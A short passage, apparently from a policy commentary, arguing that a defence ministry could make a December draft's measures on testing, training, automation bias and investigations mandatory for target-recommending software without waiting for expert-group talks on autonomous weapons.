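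The expert group's new mandate concerns autonomous weapons, so the next two years of talks will probably not supply that detail. Without waiting for the talks, a defence ministry could order its own staff to apply the December draft's measures on testing, training, automation bias and investigations to any software that recommends targets, and could change each "should" to "must".
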